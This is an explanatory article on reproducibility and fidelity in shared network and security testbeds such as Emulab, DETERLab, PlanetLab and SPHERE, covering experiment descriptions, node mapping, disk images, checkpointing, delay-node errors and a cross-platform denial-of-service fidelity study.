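# Reproducibility lessons from network and security research testbeds such as Emulab and DETERLab

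## What shared research testbeds are and what it means to repeat an experiment

A network testbed is a shared facility that lends researchers machines and connects them into the network each experiment needs. A researcher studying how a new protocol performs over a slow link, or how fast a worm spreads through an office network, lists the computers and links required. The testbed's software picks free machines from a pool, connects them through switches as requested, loads an operating system onto each and gives the researcher full control of them until the experiment ends. Two of the best known testbeds are Emulab, which the University of Utah opened to the public in October 2000, and DETERLab, which the University of Southern California (USC) ran for security research from 2004 to 2024.

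Few laboratories could afford this much equipment for themselves. *Creating Repeatable Computer Science and Networking Experiments on Shared, Public Testbeds*, by Edwards, Liu and Riga, tells newcomers that sharing it also lets anyone who doubts a result borrow the same machines, or equivalent ones, and run the experiment again. Access to the machines doesn't guarantee that the second researcher will get the same result, or that the original result was correct.

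### Simulation, emulation and the live network

In *An Integrated Experimental Environment for Distributed Systems and Networks* (2002), Emulab's builders, White, Lepreau and colleagues, explained why researchers would want a facility like theirs. They compared the ease of use, control and realism of the three usual ways of studying a network, and found that none met researchers' needs on its own. The comparison is fair, although they had a stake in the result because their own system combined all three approaches.

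In a simulation, a program computes the network's behaviour from a software model, without running real hosts. The researcher controls everything and can repeat the computation at will, but the results omit whatever the model leaves out. White and colleagues gave the example of a heavily loaded computer, which slows down because arriving packets constantly interrupt it. A model of idealised hosts may miss this effect.

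A live network has real hosts, traffic and faults, but nobody can recreate exactly the same conditions. An experimenter usually cannot change the routers in the middle or see what happens inside them.

Emulation sits between these two. It runs real operating systems and programs over a network whose delays, speeds and losses are set by the experimenter. Emulab did this mostly with a program called Dummynet, running on a delay node, a machine in the middle of a link that slows, limits or drops the traffic passing through. Bugs and quirks in real software therefore still show up, while the experimenter controls the network. But somebody has to invent the network conditions, and the machinery that imposes them can add effects of its own. The size of experiments is also limited, because each host needs a real computer or a share of one.

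Before Emulab, setting up a test network by hand was tedious. White and colleagues had a student with solid Linux experience set up a six-machine network manually. Even after learning and rehearsing the procedure, the student took 3.25 hours, while their software took under three minutes.

Researchers can also use one method to check another. Simulator developers keep test scenarios with known outcomes, and White and colleagues ran one of these both in the simulator and on real machines. In this scenario, the network drops a single packet from a stream sent over TCP, the protocol that most Internet connections use to resend lost data. The simulated sender and a machine running the operating system FreeBSD 4.5 both detected the loss and resent the packet at once. A machine running FreeBSD 4.3 waited for a timer to expire, and its throughput fell badly. The cause was an uninitialised variable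 in the operating system. The simulator alone could not have exposed this bug because it did not run FreeBSD's code, and losing exactly that packet every time would have been very hard on the open Internet.

They also compared emulation with the live Internet, using a program derived from the game DOOM. Five automatic players each sent packets to all the others, up to 30 times a second, and waited for everyone's packets before the next round. Over fast links, the game ran at a median of 29 rounds a second on the Internet and 28 in emulation. With some slower links mixed in, it ran at 21 on both. The number of resent packets matched less well on the slower network, at 1.7 per trial live and 2.8 emulated, but with so few it is hard to make much of the gap. The test covered only one application, with as few as four runs per configuration, but it does show that an emulated network can come close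 to the live Internet on the measure that matters most to a particular program.

PlanetLab was a live testbed, where experiments exchanged packets with ordinary computers across the actual Internet. Thirty researchers met at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley in March 2002, and Intel offered to buy the first 100 servers. By October those servers were running at 42 sites, according to Systems Approach's *It's Been a Fun Ride* (2020), an account by the project's leader. *Understanding and Resolving Conflicts on PlanetLab* reports that after six years the testbed had nearly 1,000 machines at more than 470 sites, and that over 4,700 researchers had used it.

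In *Using PlanetLab for Network Research*, PlanetLab operators Spring, Peterson and colleagues (2005) sorted common complaints about the testbed by how true they were, and listed "Results are not reproducible" first among the true ones. An experiment that runs for an hour captures the network only during that hour. About 30% of the machines were down at any given time, and on a typical day 15 to 20 failed and as many came back, so the set of available machines kept changing. Spring and colleagues advised repeating experiments until the statistics were sound, and running services for months so that trends could emerge. They also regarded surprises as a benefit, because designers learn from seeing a system meet conditions they never planned for.

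Spring and colleagues also acknowledged that PlanetLab did not fully represent the Internet. Most of its sites sat on research and education networks, which have a lot of capacity and little competition for it. Only 26 of the 276 sites in 2005 were purely on the commercial Internet. A researcher's claim that a new routing method beats the Internet's normal routing is therefore suspect if the better routes cross academic networks that normal routing policy puts off limits. A claim to have found the best route available might still stand on the same data. In their view, no testbed, simulator or emulator is inherently representative of the Internet, so a live network needs the same scrutiny as an artificial one.

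PlanetLab closed in the United States at the end of May 2020. PlanetLab Europe carried on, and in April 2026 it turned its old site into an archive and directed users to a successor, PlanetLab V3.

### From Emulab to SPHERE

Emulab refers to both the Utah facility and the software that runs it. In 2002 the Utah cluster had 168 PCs, and the University of Kentucky had a second cluster of 50. According to Emulab's project page, the software was later installed at more than two dozen sites around the world. The testbed could take machines back from idle experiments so that other users could have them. From a year of logs, White and colleagues estimated that Utah would otherwise have needed 1,064 machines to give the same service.

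DETER, the project behind DETERLab, began in 2004 with money from the US Department of Homeland Security and the National Science Foundation. It extended Emulab's software and used it for security experiments, which were isolated from the Internet by default. By 2010 the testbed had about 400 general-purpose computers, split between USC and the University of California at Berkeley, and 1,387 users in 14 countries, according to Mirkovic, Benzel and colleagues (2010), in *The DETER Project*.

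According to the page of its successor, SPHERE, DETERLab served 389 research teams and 1,042 researchers in 46 countries over its lifetime, plus 230 classes with more than 20,000 students. By headcount, it was mainly a teaching facility. The count of researchers is lower than the 2010 count of users, probably because the earlier number included people who used the testbed for a class.

The Utah group meanwhile moved towards cloud computing. *Introducing CloudLab* (Ricci and Eide, 2014) presented a testbed on which researchers build their own clouds. CloudLab reuses Emulab's software and has almost 1,000 machines at three main sites, in Utah, Wisconsin and South Carolina. *The Design and Operation of CloudLab* (Duplyakin, Ricci and colleagues, 2019) reported that the testbed had more than 4,000 users by July 2019.

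SPHERE (Security and Privacy Heterogeneous Environment for Reproducible Experimentation) replaced DETERLab. The National Science Foundation funded it in October 2023 as a four-year construction project, and it opened to beta users in July 2024. Mirkovic, Kocoloski and Balenson report in *Enabling Reproducibility through the SPHERE Research Infrastructure* that by December 2024 the team had moved DETERLab's users to SPHERE and decommissioned the old testbed. The plans include about 200 servers, 400 small embedded computers, 500 household and office devices such as cameras and doorbells, and working models of industrial plants, along with services for storing and sharing the materials behind published papers. SPHERE was still in beta in March 2026, when Mirkovic and Balenson, in *SPHERE*, counted around 130 researchers and between 200 and 1,000 students a semester.

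Emulab has outlived DETERLab and now runs as one of several clusters that researchers reach through CloudLab. Vipat (2026) asked in *Emulab d820 availability* in April why one type of Emulab machine had become unavailable. Staff found that the machines had been dropping out of service automatically after failures, and put them back within hours. Posts on CloudLab's user mailing list show staff still fixing Emulab faults in August 2026 and answering questions about its storage in September.

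### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Researchers use these words loosely, and in computing they have used two of them in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes much of the research on networks, defines them formally because it awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Its definitions depend on who runs the experiment and whose setup they use.

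| Term | Team | Setup | ACM's term before the 2020 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same | The same | Repeatability |
| Reproducibility | A different one | The original team's | Replicability |
| Replicability | A different one | Its own | Reproducibility |

The last column reflects ACM's decision to swap the two terms. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that ACM did this after talks with the US standards body for information, to match usage in other sciences. Under the current wording, a team reproduces a computational result when it uses the original authors' artifacts, meaning the software, data and instructions they shared. It replicates the result when it develops everything independently.

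Older papers use "reproducibility" and "replicability" the other way round. *The Dagstuhl Beginners Guide to Reproducibility for Experimental Networking Research* (Bajpai, Kellerer and colleagues, 2019) followed ACM's rules at the time, so what it calls replicability is now called reproducibility. ACM's archived page of the old rules now has headings that contradict the text under them. Anyone reading papers from both before and after 2020 has to check how each one defines the term before accepting its claim.

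For all three, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires results to agree within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment, rather than match exactly. They must be close enough that the paper's main claims still hold.

A shared testbed makes reproduction much easier because the second team can use the same equipment as the first. It helps less with replication because two teams on the same testbed also share its faults, so their agreement can't show whether those faults affected the results.

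### Repeatable and still wrong

White and colleagues measured a small case of this. They set a delay node to hold every packet for 5 milliseconds in each direction, sent large packets (1,518 bytes) through it at the highest rate it could sustain, and timed the round trip. It should have taken 10 milliseconds, but they measured 11.187 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 0.008.

The measurement is highly repeatable, but it is about 12% too high. The error is nearly 150 times the standard deviation, so more trials would not have revealed the problem, and another team using the same machines would have got the same wrong value. The error came from the delay node, which took time to forward each packet, and longer for large packets than small ones. With the delay set to zero, the round trip still took 1.225 milliseconds. Subtracting that from the measured value gives 9.962 milliseconds,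 which is within 0.4% of the target.

An emulation error is a result that comes from the testbed's machinery rather than the system under study. White and colleagues caught this one because they knew the correct result beforehand. Someone testing a new protocol won't have that knowledge and needs another way to check.

How much the error matters depends on the experiment. With the delay set to 300 milliseconds each way, the same node was off by only 0.15%, which is too small to notice in a study of intercontinental links. For a network within one city, an extra millisecond could change the result. Fidelity therefore means how closely a test network behaves like the real network it represents, in the respects that matter to the question asked, so the same test network can have high fidelity for one experiment and low fidelity for another.

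*The DETER Project* has the experimenter first work out which aspects of the experiment must match the real world, and how closely, and then find a suitable model or configuration for each. Edwards and colleagues recommend drawing a boundary around the system under test. Everything inside the boundary must be faithful to the real world, but the surroundings can be less accurate.

This advice is sensible but sometimes very hard to follow. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, where floods of traffic from many machines overwhelm a target, the surroundings are the Internet. *The DETER Project* notes that little detailed data exists on the Internet's layout and traffic, and that researchers must heavily transform the data that does exist before it fits a few hundred similar machines. The testbed's users tended to see that work as overhead and often skimped on it, and they ended up with flawed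 methods or results.

Builders of AI test networks face the same two demands. An AI test network, often called a cyber range, is an emulated network of several hosts in which an AI agent attempts an intrusion, for example by starting on an ordinary computer and working its way to a protected server. Testers want to apply the results to real organisations, so the hosts, services and defences must resemble real ones in the ways that help or hinder an attacker. They also want to compare agents, so every run must begin with the same network in the same defined state. An agent may take different steps on each run even in identical conditions. If the network also varies, testers cannot tell whether the agent or the network caused a difference in score.

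## Rebuilding the same network from a written description

A researcher gives Emulab a text file that lists the network's computers and links and can also include a timetable of events. Emulab keeps this description after taking the network apart, so it can rebuild the network months later.

One reason to work this way is that the chance of a flawless manual setup shrinks quickly as a network grows. Edwards and colleagues suppose that a person gets each configuration step right 90% of the time. A machine that needs ten steps would then be right only 35% of the time, and five such machines would all be right about once in 200 attempts. If a script carries out the steps, the person only has to start it. The 90% is an invented figure, and real mistakes probably aren't independent, so these odds are only illustrative.

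### A two-node example

*An Experimentation Workbench for Replayable Networking Research* (Eide, Stoller and Lepreau, 2007) includes a complete file for an experiment with one client and one server. The file is about twenty lines long and is written in an extended version of the language used by ns, a widely used network simulator. Emulab's builders chose that language so that researchers could run the same file in the simulator and on real machines.

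The static part of the file defines two nodes, `cnode` and `snode`, and joins them with a 100-megabit-per-second local network that adds no delay. It also gives each node a program agent, which is testbed software that starts programs on command.

The dynamic part describes the events. On the client, the agent runs `setup.sh` and, when that finishes, `client.sh`. On the server, the agent runs `server.sh`. A master sequence starts the server's events without waiting for them to finish, then runs the client's events to completion. The final lines schedule this sequence for time zero.

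When the researcher submits the file, Emulab checks it and stores the result in a database. Nothing happens to any machine until the researcher "swaps in" the experiment. Emulab then picks two free PCs, makes sure each has the right disk contents, connects them and reboots them. As they start up, they fetch their host names, addresses, routes and user accounts from a central server. The agents run the scheduled events, or the researcher logs in and works by hand. When the researcher "swaps out" the experiment, Emulab releases the PCs but keeps the description so the researcher can swap it in again.

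Even in this small example, the file leaves parts of the experiment unspecified. It names no operating system or type of PC, so Emulab uses its defaults, which can change over time. The file also holds only the names of the three scripts, so somebody could edit `client.sh` between two runs without changing the description. Eide and colleagues counted this among the faults of Emulab's original design, and their workbench stores the scripts and input data together with the description.

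The file also doesn't make the client wait until the server is ready. Emulab starts `server.sh` and `setup.sh` at almost the same moment, so if `setup.sh` finishes early on one run, the client may try to connect too soon and fail.

Events can also change the network during a run. For example, one line can take a link down 10.5 seconds after the start. Because the description is a program, it can loop through many settings, and Emulab can run the resulting experiments unattended. White and colleagues report that two researchers tested a file system called Armada this way, with every combination of seven bandwidths, five delays, three program settings and four configurations. The 420 tests took 30 hours on 20 machines.

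### Choosing the machines

A two-node network can run on almost any pair of free PCs. Larger networks are harder to place because Emulab's machines plug into several switches, and the links between switches have limited capacity. In 2003 Utah's PCs shared three switches, with 2 gigabits per second between them. If Emulab put two neighbouring nodes that exchanged a lot of traffic on different switches, their traffic would compete with traffic from other experiments for that capacity. A researcher could easily mistake the slowdown for a property of the system under test.

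*A Solver for the Network Testbed Mapping Problem* (Ricci, Alfeld and Lepreau, 2003) illustrates the mapping problem with six nodes. Nodes A, B and C form one group, nodes D, E and F form another, and a single link joins the groups. The best solution puts each group on its own switch, so that only one link crosses between the switches. Any other split would overload the connection between them.

A person can see the answer for six nodes, but the general problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. McGeer, Andersen and Schwab (2012), in *The Network Testbed Mapping Problem*, later gave another proof of its difficulty for clusters with limited bandwidth between switches. Emulab's solver, a program called `assign`, therefore looks for a good placement rather than the best one. It uses simulated annealing, a search method that works by trial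 and error:

1. The solver assigns each requested node to a suitable machine.
2. It moves one node to a different machine and scores the new placement. Lower scores are better. By default, each machine in use adds 0.20, each link between switches adds 0.20, and each link within a switch adds only 0.02.
3. It keeps the change if the score improves. Sometimes it keeps a worse placement too, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but it does this less and less often as the search goes on.

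The solver counts broken requirements, such as an overloaded link between switches or a node without the requested hardware, separately from the score. The search may pass through placements that break a requirement, but the final placement must break none. If the solver finds no such placement, the request fails, and the solver lists the problems with its best attempt so the researcher can see what to change.

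The solver gets much of its speed by treating identical machines on the same switch as interchangeable. This reduced Utah's 168 PCs to four groups. When Ricci and colleagues turned this grouping off in a test with artificial networks, the solver took about a hundred times as long.

The solver also took under 2.5 seconds on each of 3,113 requests that Emulab users had submitted. For about 93% of the requests, the typical score over ten attempts matched the best score. This shows that the solver is consistent, but better solutions could exist, because the best score also came from the solver.

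Ricci and colleagues showed the solver's benefit more clearly in a simulation that queued the same requests and assumed each experiment lasted 24 hours. The testbed finished the queue in 194 days with the solver and 604 days with random placements that still met every requirement. Random placement was slower because the links between switches filled up when only about five experiments were running, whereas the solver fitted in 16 on average before machines ran out. Random placement is a weak baseline, though, and Ricci and colleagues acknowledge that a simple greedy method would have been a useful comparison.

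### Refusing what the testbed cannot run properly

Emulab refuses an experiment if the solver can't meet all its requirements with the machines and links that are free, a policy called admission control. Hermenier and Ricci explain in *How to Build a Better Testbed* that this policy is meant to keep bottlenecks in Emulab's own wiring from affecting the results. A refusal is inconvenient, but the researcher knows about it, whereas an overloaded link could spoil a result without anyone noticing.

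Admission control protected the experiments that ran, but it also turned away many others and influenced which experiments people chose to run. Hermenier and Ricci studied more than 500,000 networks that users submitted between 2003 and 2011. Emulab accepted only about half of the requests for 20 nodes, even though 20 machines made up just 3% of the testbed. Machines were often free, but they were old ones that few people wanted. Some users made their experiments smaller to get them accepted, and others turned to multiplexing, which puts several virtual hosts on one physical machine.

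Emulab didn't always apply the rule strictly. In 2002, a single experiment could reserve most of the capacity between switches but barely use it. White and colleagues therefore let several experiments reserve the same capacity and monitored the links for heavy use, which they had not seen by publication. Fidelity on those links depended on users not all sending heavy traffic at once, and on the monitoring to detect it if they did.

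### Loading the disks

Researchers can change anything on the disks of their machines. Emulab returns a machine to a known state by overwriting its disk with a disk image, a stored copy of a whole disk.

Instead of loading a whole disk image, the testbed could have compared the files with a clean copy and replaced only those that had changed. White and colleagues found that just comparing the files' timestamps took over 50% longer than loading the whole image. Someone could also falsify the timestamps and leave altered files behind for the next user. The method also fails if the last experiment damaged the file system.

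Emulab's first image loader took 29 minutes. Its replacement, Frisbee, took 88 seconds to load one machine and 117 seconds to load 80 at once, because the server sends the same stream of data to all of them. Frisbee also skips the empty parts of a disk. One standard image of a 3-gigabyte partition shrank to 156 megabytes, compared with 473 megabytes using ordinary compression.

When Frisbee skips empty space, it can leave old data in the unused parts of the disk. The new user sees the same files every time, but two freshly loaded disks may not match bit for bit. This would affect few network experiments, although it might affect a study of recovering deleted files.

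Repeated trials were a more serious exception. Researchers often swapped out one experiment and immediately swapped in a very similar one. Reloading the disks in between took a few minutes, so Emulab could skip it when giving a machine back to the same project. A file left over from one trial could then affect the next. White and colleagues thought this was rare, but it could happen in a series of similar trials, where researchers most need every run to start from the same state.

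A testbed can avoid the problem by keeping nothing on disk. *Saving and Recovering Systems* (Tekeser-Glasz, Gallenmüller and Simon, 2023) describes test machines at the Technical University of Munich that have no persistent storage and load a fresh system over the network each time they start.

Researchers can also make their own images. Edwards and colleagues did so for a routing experiment because installing the routing software took about 40 minutes. They advise also keeping a record of how to build the image, since a finished image contains the software but doesn't show how it was installed. Lin, Hibler and colleagues write in *Using Deduplicating Storage for Efficient Disk Image Deployment* that large facilities have to manage thousands of images. They built a storage service for Emulab that takes advantage of the data that similar images share.

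### Separate networks for control and for experiments

Every Emulab machine at Utah connects to two networks. The experimental network carries the traffic under study and has no connection to the outside world. The control network connects to the Internet and carries logins, disk images, event messages and files from a shared server.

Emulab builds each experiment's network out of virtual local area networks, or VLANs. A switch passes traffic only between machines on the same VLAN, so the client and server in the two-node example can share a switch with dozens of other machines and still exchange traffic only with each other. White and colleagues tested their switches and found that heavy traffic on one VLAN didn't slow down another.

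If control traffic used the experimental network, it would interfere with the measurements. Suppose `client.sh` measures how fast the client can download from the server over their 100-megabit link, and the server saves its log to the shared file server over the same link. If the log takes up 10 megabits per second, the download can't exceed 90, and the result will vary with the amount of logging. A shared network would also make experiments harder to control, since an event that took the link down, for example, could cut the researcher off from the machines.

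The control network can get congested too. When Emulab rebooted many machines at once, some control packets were lost and machines failed to start, so its developers added a ten-second pause after every eight reboots. Control work also uses a machine's processor and disk, even when it has a separate network, so a program that writes large logs to the file server can still slow down the system under test on the same machine.

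### What stays the same the next time

When a researcher swaps an experiment back in, Emulab restores the network's layout, link settings, disk images, configuration and scheduled events. It also gives the nodes the same names and addresses, so scripts that refer to a server by its address still work even though the server is now a different PC.

When Emulab rebuilds a network from its description, it may well use different physical machines, because it accepts any that meet the description. So a broken PC needn't delay an experiment. But in 2003, researchers who asked for just "a PC" could get one that ran at either 600 or 850 megahertz. They could instead ask for a particular model, or for all their nodes to be the same model without choosing which, though even machines of the same model can perform differently.

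Emulab kept its old PCs partly so that people could reproduce earlier results on them. Hermenier and Ricci reported that by 2011 hardly anyone was requesting those PCs by name.

A disk image doesn't include firmware, the built-in software that starts a computer and operates its parts. If the testbed's staff update the firmware, an old image will run on the new version.

Anything the researcher wrote to the local disks is lost after release unless they copied it to the file server or saved a new image. Downloads are also a risk. If `setup.sh` installs the latest version of a package from a public server, Emulab may fetch a different version when it reruns the script a month later, or the server may be gone. Researchers can avoid this by putting the software in the image.

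### Saving a network while it is running

An ordinary swap-out also wipes the machines' memory, including every running program. According to Radhakrishnan's *Stateful-Swapping in the Emulab Network Testbed* (2008), researchers then had to rebuild that state by hand, which was tedious and sometimes impossible.

The Utah group wanted Emulab to save the state of a running experiment. In *Time-travel in Closed Distributed Systems*, Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2006) described a researcher going home for the night while Emulab saved the experiment's memory, disks and network, then carrying on where they had left off. They wrote in November 2006 that almost all the major parts were finished. Their main results came out more than two years later in *Transparent Checkpoints of Closed Distributed Systems in Emulab* (Burtsev, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2009), which presented a system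 that could take a checkpoint, a saved copy of the whole running network. They had implemented most of the system for swapping experiments out with their state intact, but had shown it only on a non-production version of Emulab.

Pausing and saving a running experiment is hard partly because of clocks. If a machine stops for an hour and its clock then jumps forward, programs that were waiting for a reply will time out. Burtsev and colleagues therefore ran each node as a virtual machine, a computer imitated in software, and changed its Linux system so that the clock stopped along with everything except the code that did the saving.

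The machines also have to stop at the same moment, which is impossible to do perfectly. Burtsev and colleagues synchronised the clocks over the control network, but even in ideal conditions they could differ by 200 microseconds. If the sender stops first, the traffic reaching the receiver has a gap, and if the receiver stops first, packets arrive at a machine that is no longer running. On the fast link in their tests, a packet arrived every 18 microseconds on average, so about 11 could arrive in 200 microseconds. The system can store these packets and deliver them later, but then newer packets have to wait behind them. Delivering the stored packets faster creates a burst that wasn't in the original traffic.

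Many more packets may be in transit on a link with a long delay. A link that carries 100 megabits per second with a 50-millisecond delay can hold 625,000 bytes, or more than 400 full-size packets. Nobody could save them all on the Internet, but Emulab holds most of them in the memory of a delay node, so Burtsev and colleagues saved the contents of the delay nodes too.

To find out how much the checkpoints disturbed an experiment, they took one every five seconds while running various tests.

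| Test | Normal behaviour | Around a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Timer loop lasting 20 ms | 97% of loops within 0.028 ms | Up to 0.08 ms off |
| Processor-heavy job lasting 236.6 ms | 90% of jobs within 9 ms | Up to 27 ms off |
| Gap between packets on a 1-gigabit link | 0.018 ms on average | 5.8, 0.82, 0.40 and 0.33 ms at the first four checkpoints |

The largest gap between packets was more than 300 times the average, yet TCP didn't resend anything or change its sending behaviour. In a more realistic test, four machines shared a 3-gigabyte file using BitTorrent. Their speeds dipped slightly at each checkpoint but recovered. This disturbance is probably small enough to ignore in a study of download speeds, but it would be a problem for anyone measuring packet timing to a fraction of a millisecond.

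The processor was harder to shield. An error of 27 milliseconds is about 11% of the job's normal running time, and Burtsev and colleagues attributed it to leftover work from the checkpoint. However, the job was so sensitive that just listing a directory's contents in the virtual machine that managed the others delayed it by 5 to 7 milliseconds.

Swapping a whole experiment out and back in also meant moving its disk contents. For one machine that wrote 275 megabytes of new data each session, saving took about 60 seconds and restoring about 35. Restoring was that quick only because the machine resumed before all its data had arrived. While the rest was still copying, a disk-heavy program took 19% longer than usual.

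The method works only for a closed network, because systems outside it keep running while the experiment is paused. Burtsev and colleagues had to translate the timestamps on files from Emulab's file server, and a connection to an outside website would probably have timed out before the experiment resumed. The nodes also had to be virtual machines, but most Emulab users wanted direct access to the hardware.

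Restoring a checkpoint does not guarantee that the experiment will continue the same way. Small differences in timing can change the order in which packets arrive, and the experiment may take another course. In their prototype, Burtsev and colleagues treated every restart as a new branch in the experiment's history and left exact replay for future work.

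## Imitating links and routers, and the errors this introduced

Emulab can restore a link's settings from a written description, but it still has to make a short cable behave like a long-distance link. It used delay nodes to do this, and it used ordinary PCs as routers. Both can distort results, sometimes badly, and the settings responsible are often defaults that the researcher never chose.

### How a delay node shapes traffic

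A sample file from White and colleagues contains this line:

`$ns duplex-link $router $dest 1.5Mb 20ms DropTail`

One experiment requests a two-way link that carries 1.5 megabits per second (Mbps) with a delay of 20 milliseconds. The link's delay node, a PC running Dummynet, acts as an Ethernet bridge, so it passes packets along without appearing as a stop on the route.

Ricci, Duerig and colleagues, in *The Flexlab Approach to Realistic Evaluation of Networked Systems*, explain that Dummynet uses two queues. On the link above, a packet goes through these steps:

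1. The packet joins the bandwidth queue. If the queue is full, Dummynet drops the packet, which is what `DropTail` means.
2. Packets leave this queue at the speed set for the link. At 1.5 Mbps, a 1,500-byte packet takes 8 milliseconds.
3. The packet moves to the delay queue, waits there for 20 milliseconds and continues to its destination.

The line leaves out the length of the bandwidth queue. Emulab and DETER used a default of 50 packets, according to *Emulation versus Simulation* (Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff, 2006). At 1.5 Mbps, a queue of 50 full-size packets takes 400 milliseconds to empty, which is 20 times the delay the researcher asked for. At 100 Mbps it takes only 6 milliseconds, so the default can dominate the behaviour of a slow link while hardly affecting a fast one.

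Timing also caused errors, because a delay node releases packets when its operating system's clock ticks. At 100 ticks a second, a common setting at the time, traffic on a busy 100 Mbps link would come out in clumps of about 80 packets instead of a steady stream. These problems weren't confined to Emulab, because Dummynet was also popular elsewhere. *Dummynet Revisited* (Carbone and Rizzo, 2009) reports that it ran on unmodified versions of FreeBSD, Mac OS X and Linux.

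Even a perfect delay node would have imposed a constant delay and loss rate unless the researcher scheduled changes. DETER's staff later built a new type of delay node because, according to DETER's *New Delay Node Commands*, real networks behave very differently from "static loss and delays". The new node could draw its delays from a probability distribution and drop packets in more complicated patterns.

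### Why a PC is an imperfect router

Any of Utah's PCs could serve as a router. When a packet arrives, the network card interrupts the processor, which works out where the packet should go and places it in a buffer for the outgoing card. This takes about as much work for a small packet as for a large one, so the PC's limit depends more on packets per second than on bits per second. If packets arrive too quickly, the processor can spend nearly all its time on interrupts and forward almost nothing, which is called receive livelock. The PC can avoid this by polling, which means checking the cards for new packets instead of letting them interrupt the processor.

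*A Device Independent Router Model* (Chertov, 2008) describes commercial routers as complex machines with several queues and several possible bottlenecks, such as processors and internal data buses. The cheaper ones aren't necessarily faster than a PC. The Cisco 3640, a router for medium-sized and large businesses, had a 100-megahertz processor and, like a PC, relied on interrupts. But it had its own queue sizes and ways of handling packets, so under the same load it could drop different packets than a PC would.

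The simulator ns-2 modeled a much simpler router, which had unlimited processing power and lost packets only when the queue for an outgoing link was full.

### One experiment on three testbeds and a simulator

In *Fidelity of Network Simulation and Emulation* (2008), Chertov, Fahmy and Shroff measured how much these differences matter by running the same denial-of-service experiment in ns-2, on Emulab, on DETER and on the Wisconsin Advanced Internet Laboratory (WAIL). WAIL used Emulab's software but also had commercial Cisco routers.

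The attack exploits the way TCP controls its speed. A TCP sender's congestion window is the number of packets it can have in transit before an acknowledgement comes back. The window grows slowly while packets get through and halves when one is lost. The attacker sends short pulses of traffic that make a router drop packets, and the sender has only the pause between pulses to recover. Whether a pulse causes a loss depends on the router's queues and processing power, so the results are very sensitive to how each platform represents a router.

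The test network had two routers joined by a link, with two computers attached to each. A sender on one side transmitted to a receiver on the other for 250 seconds. The remaining two computers sent and received the attack traffic, and the researchers could swap their roles to reverse its direction. The links ran at 100 Mbps, except in some of the WAIL tests. A 40-millisecond delay on the sender's link and another on the receiver's made the round trip 160 milliseconds. The link between the routers had no delay because WAIL couldn't add one there.

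Chertov and colleagues used the same basic ns-2 script everywhere. They tried pauses between pulses from half a second to 20 seconds and ran each simulation or testbed experiment ten times, reporting averages with 95% confidence intervals. In a perfectly regular simulation, the pulses and the TCP traffic can synchronize in a way they wouldn't on real systems. To reduce this effect, the researchers lengthened each simulated pulse and pause by a random amount of up to 10 milliseconds.

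They took care to keep the delay nodes from affecting the results. Their 2006 study had used Dummynet, but this time they ran Click, a software router that researchers can assemble from small components. They set the clock on each delay node to 1,000 ticks a second and gave each node one link to shape instead of Emulab's usual two. They also chose machines fast enough to avoid dropping packets. The differences they found are therefore more likely to have come from the routers.

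### What a simple model predicts

The researchers also calculated how fast the transfer should go during the attack. Let t be the pause between pulses and rtt the round-trip time, both in seconds. The receiver acknowledges every other packet, so the window grows by about half a packet per round trip. Between pulses it grows by

α = t / (2 rtt).

If the window is W packets just before one pulse, it is W/2 + α just before the next. After enough pulses it settles into a steady pattern, rising to 2α before each pulse and falling to α after it. The average lies halfway between:

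W_avg = 3t / (4 rtt).

With a pause of 2 seconds and a round trip of 0.16 seconds, α is 6.25. The window swings between 6.25 and 12.5 packets and averages about 9.4. The sender transmits roughly one window per round trip, so with 1,505-byte packets its speed is

9.375 × 1,505 × 8 / 0.16 ≈ 705,000 bits per second,

or about 0.7 Mbps on a link that can carry 100.

The formula doesn't account for the router. It assumes that every pulse halves the sender's window once and never causes a timeout. The transfer will go faster than predicted if the router's queue is long enough to absorb a pulse, and much slower if the router drops so many packets that the sender times out.

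Simulation agreed well with the model when each pulse lasted at least one round trip, except at the shortest round-trip times. The attack worked as expected when the simulated router's queue had room for 25 or 50 packets, but with room for 100 or 150, a pulse lasting one round trip was too short to slow the transfer much. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about whether the attack worked, depending on the queue length they chose.

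### The platforms already differed without an attack

Before starting the attack, Chertov and colleagues measured the speed of an ordinary transfer on each set of routers.

| Routers | Average speed (Mbps) | Standard deviation (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|
| Emulab PCs | 83.86 | 5.871 |
| DETER PCs | 88.28 | 0.082 |
| DETER PCs running Click | 90.83 | 0.054 |
| Cisco 3640, IP filters off | 83.3 | 0.021 |
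| Cisco 3640, IP filters on | 7.3 | 0.111 |
| Cisco 7000 series, IP filters off | 24.99 | 4.53 |
| Cisco 7000 series, IP filters on | 6.37 | 0.179 |

The averages on Emulab and DETER were about 5% apart, but Emulab's results varied about 70 times as much. A researcher who ran the transfer once on each testbed could have found almost no difference or a large one.

The largest change came from turning on IP filters on a real router, the Cisco 3640, which cut the transfer's speed by 91%. These filters pass only packets with permitted addresses, and the usual security advice was to turn them on to block forged ones. With the filters on, the router had to schedule a separate process for each packet instead of handling it during the interrupt. This lowered its limit for small packets from about 14,400 a second to 1,248. The simulated router had nothing equivalent to this.

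The low speed on the Cisco 7000 routers looks more like a fault. Chertov and colleagues suspected that a hardware problem was causing occasional packet losses, which can severely slow a single fast TCP transfer. Several transfers running together did fill the link. Real equipment makes an experiment more realistic only if it works properly, and nobody knew for certain that these routers did.

### What happened under attack

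Chertov and colleagues first tested the PC routers with their default settings and pulses of 140,000 small packets a second. The simulated transfer was usually the fastest. The Emulab transfer was mostly slower than both DETER's and the model's prediction, and with half-second pauses between pulses it almost stopped because the sender kept timing out. When the researchers cut the rate by about 40%, to 85,000 packets a second, Emulab's speeds rose above the model's prediction.

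The main cause was the load on the routers. Emulab's routers each had one 850-megahertz processor, while DETER's had two 733-megahertz processors, a faster internal bus and better network cards. The researchers measured a much lower processor load on DETER. When they changed the traffic so that DETER's routers had more work and lost more packets, DETER's speeds fell to about the same level as Emulab's. This is better evidence than the hardware comparison alone because the researchers varied the load directly.

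At 64 bytes each, 140,000 packets a second use only about 72 Mbps, so they fit on the link. But a nearly full link carrying large packets carries only about 8,500 a second, so the PC had to handle more than 16 times as many packets during a pulse. The simulator modeled the link's capacity and queue space, but not this extra work.

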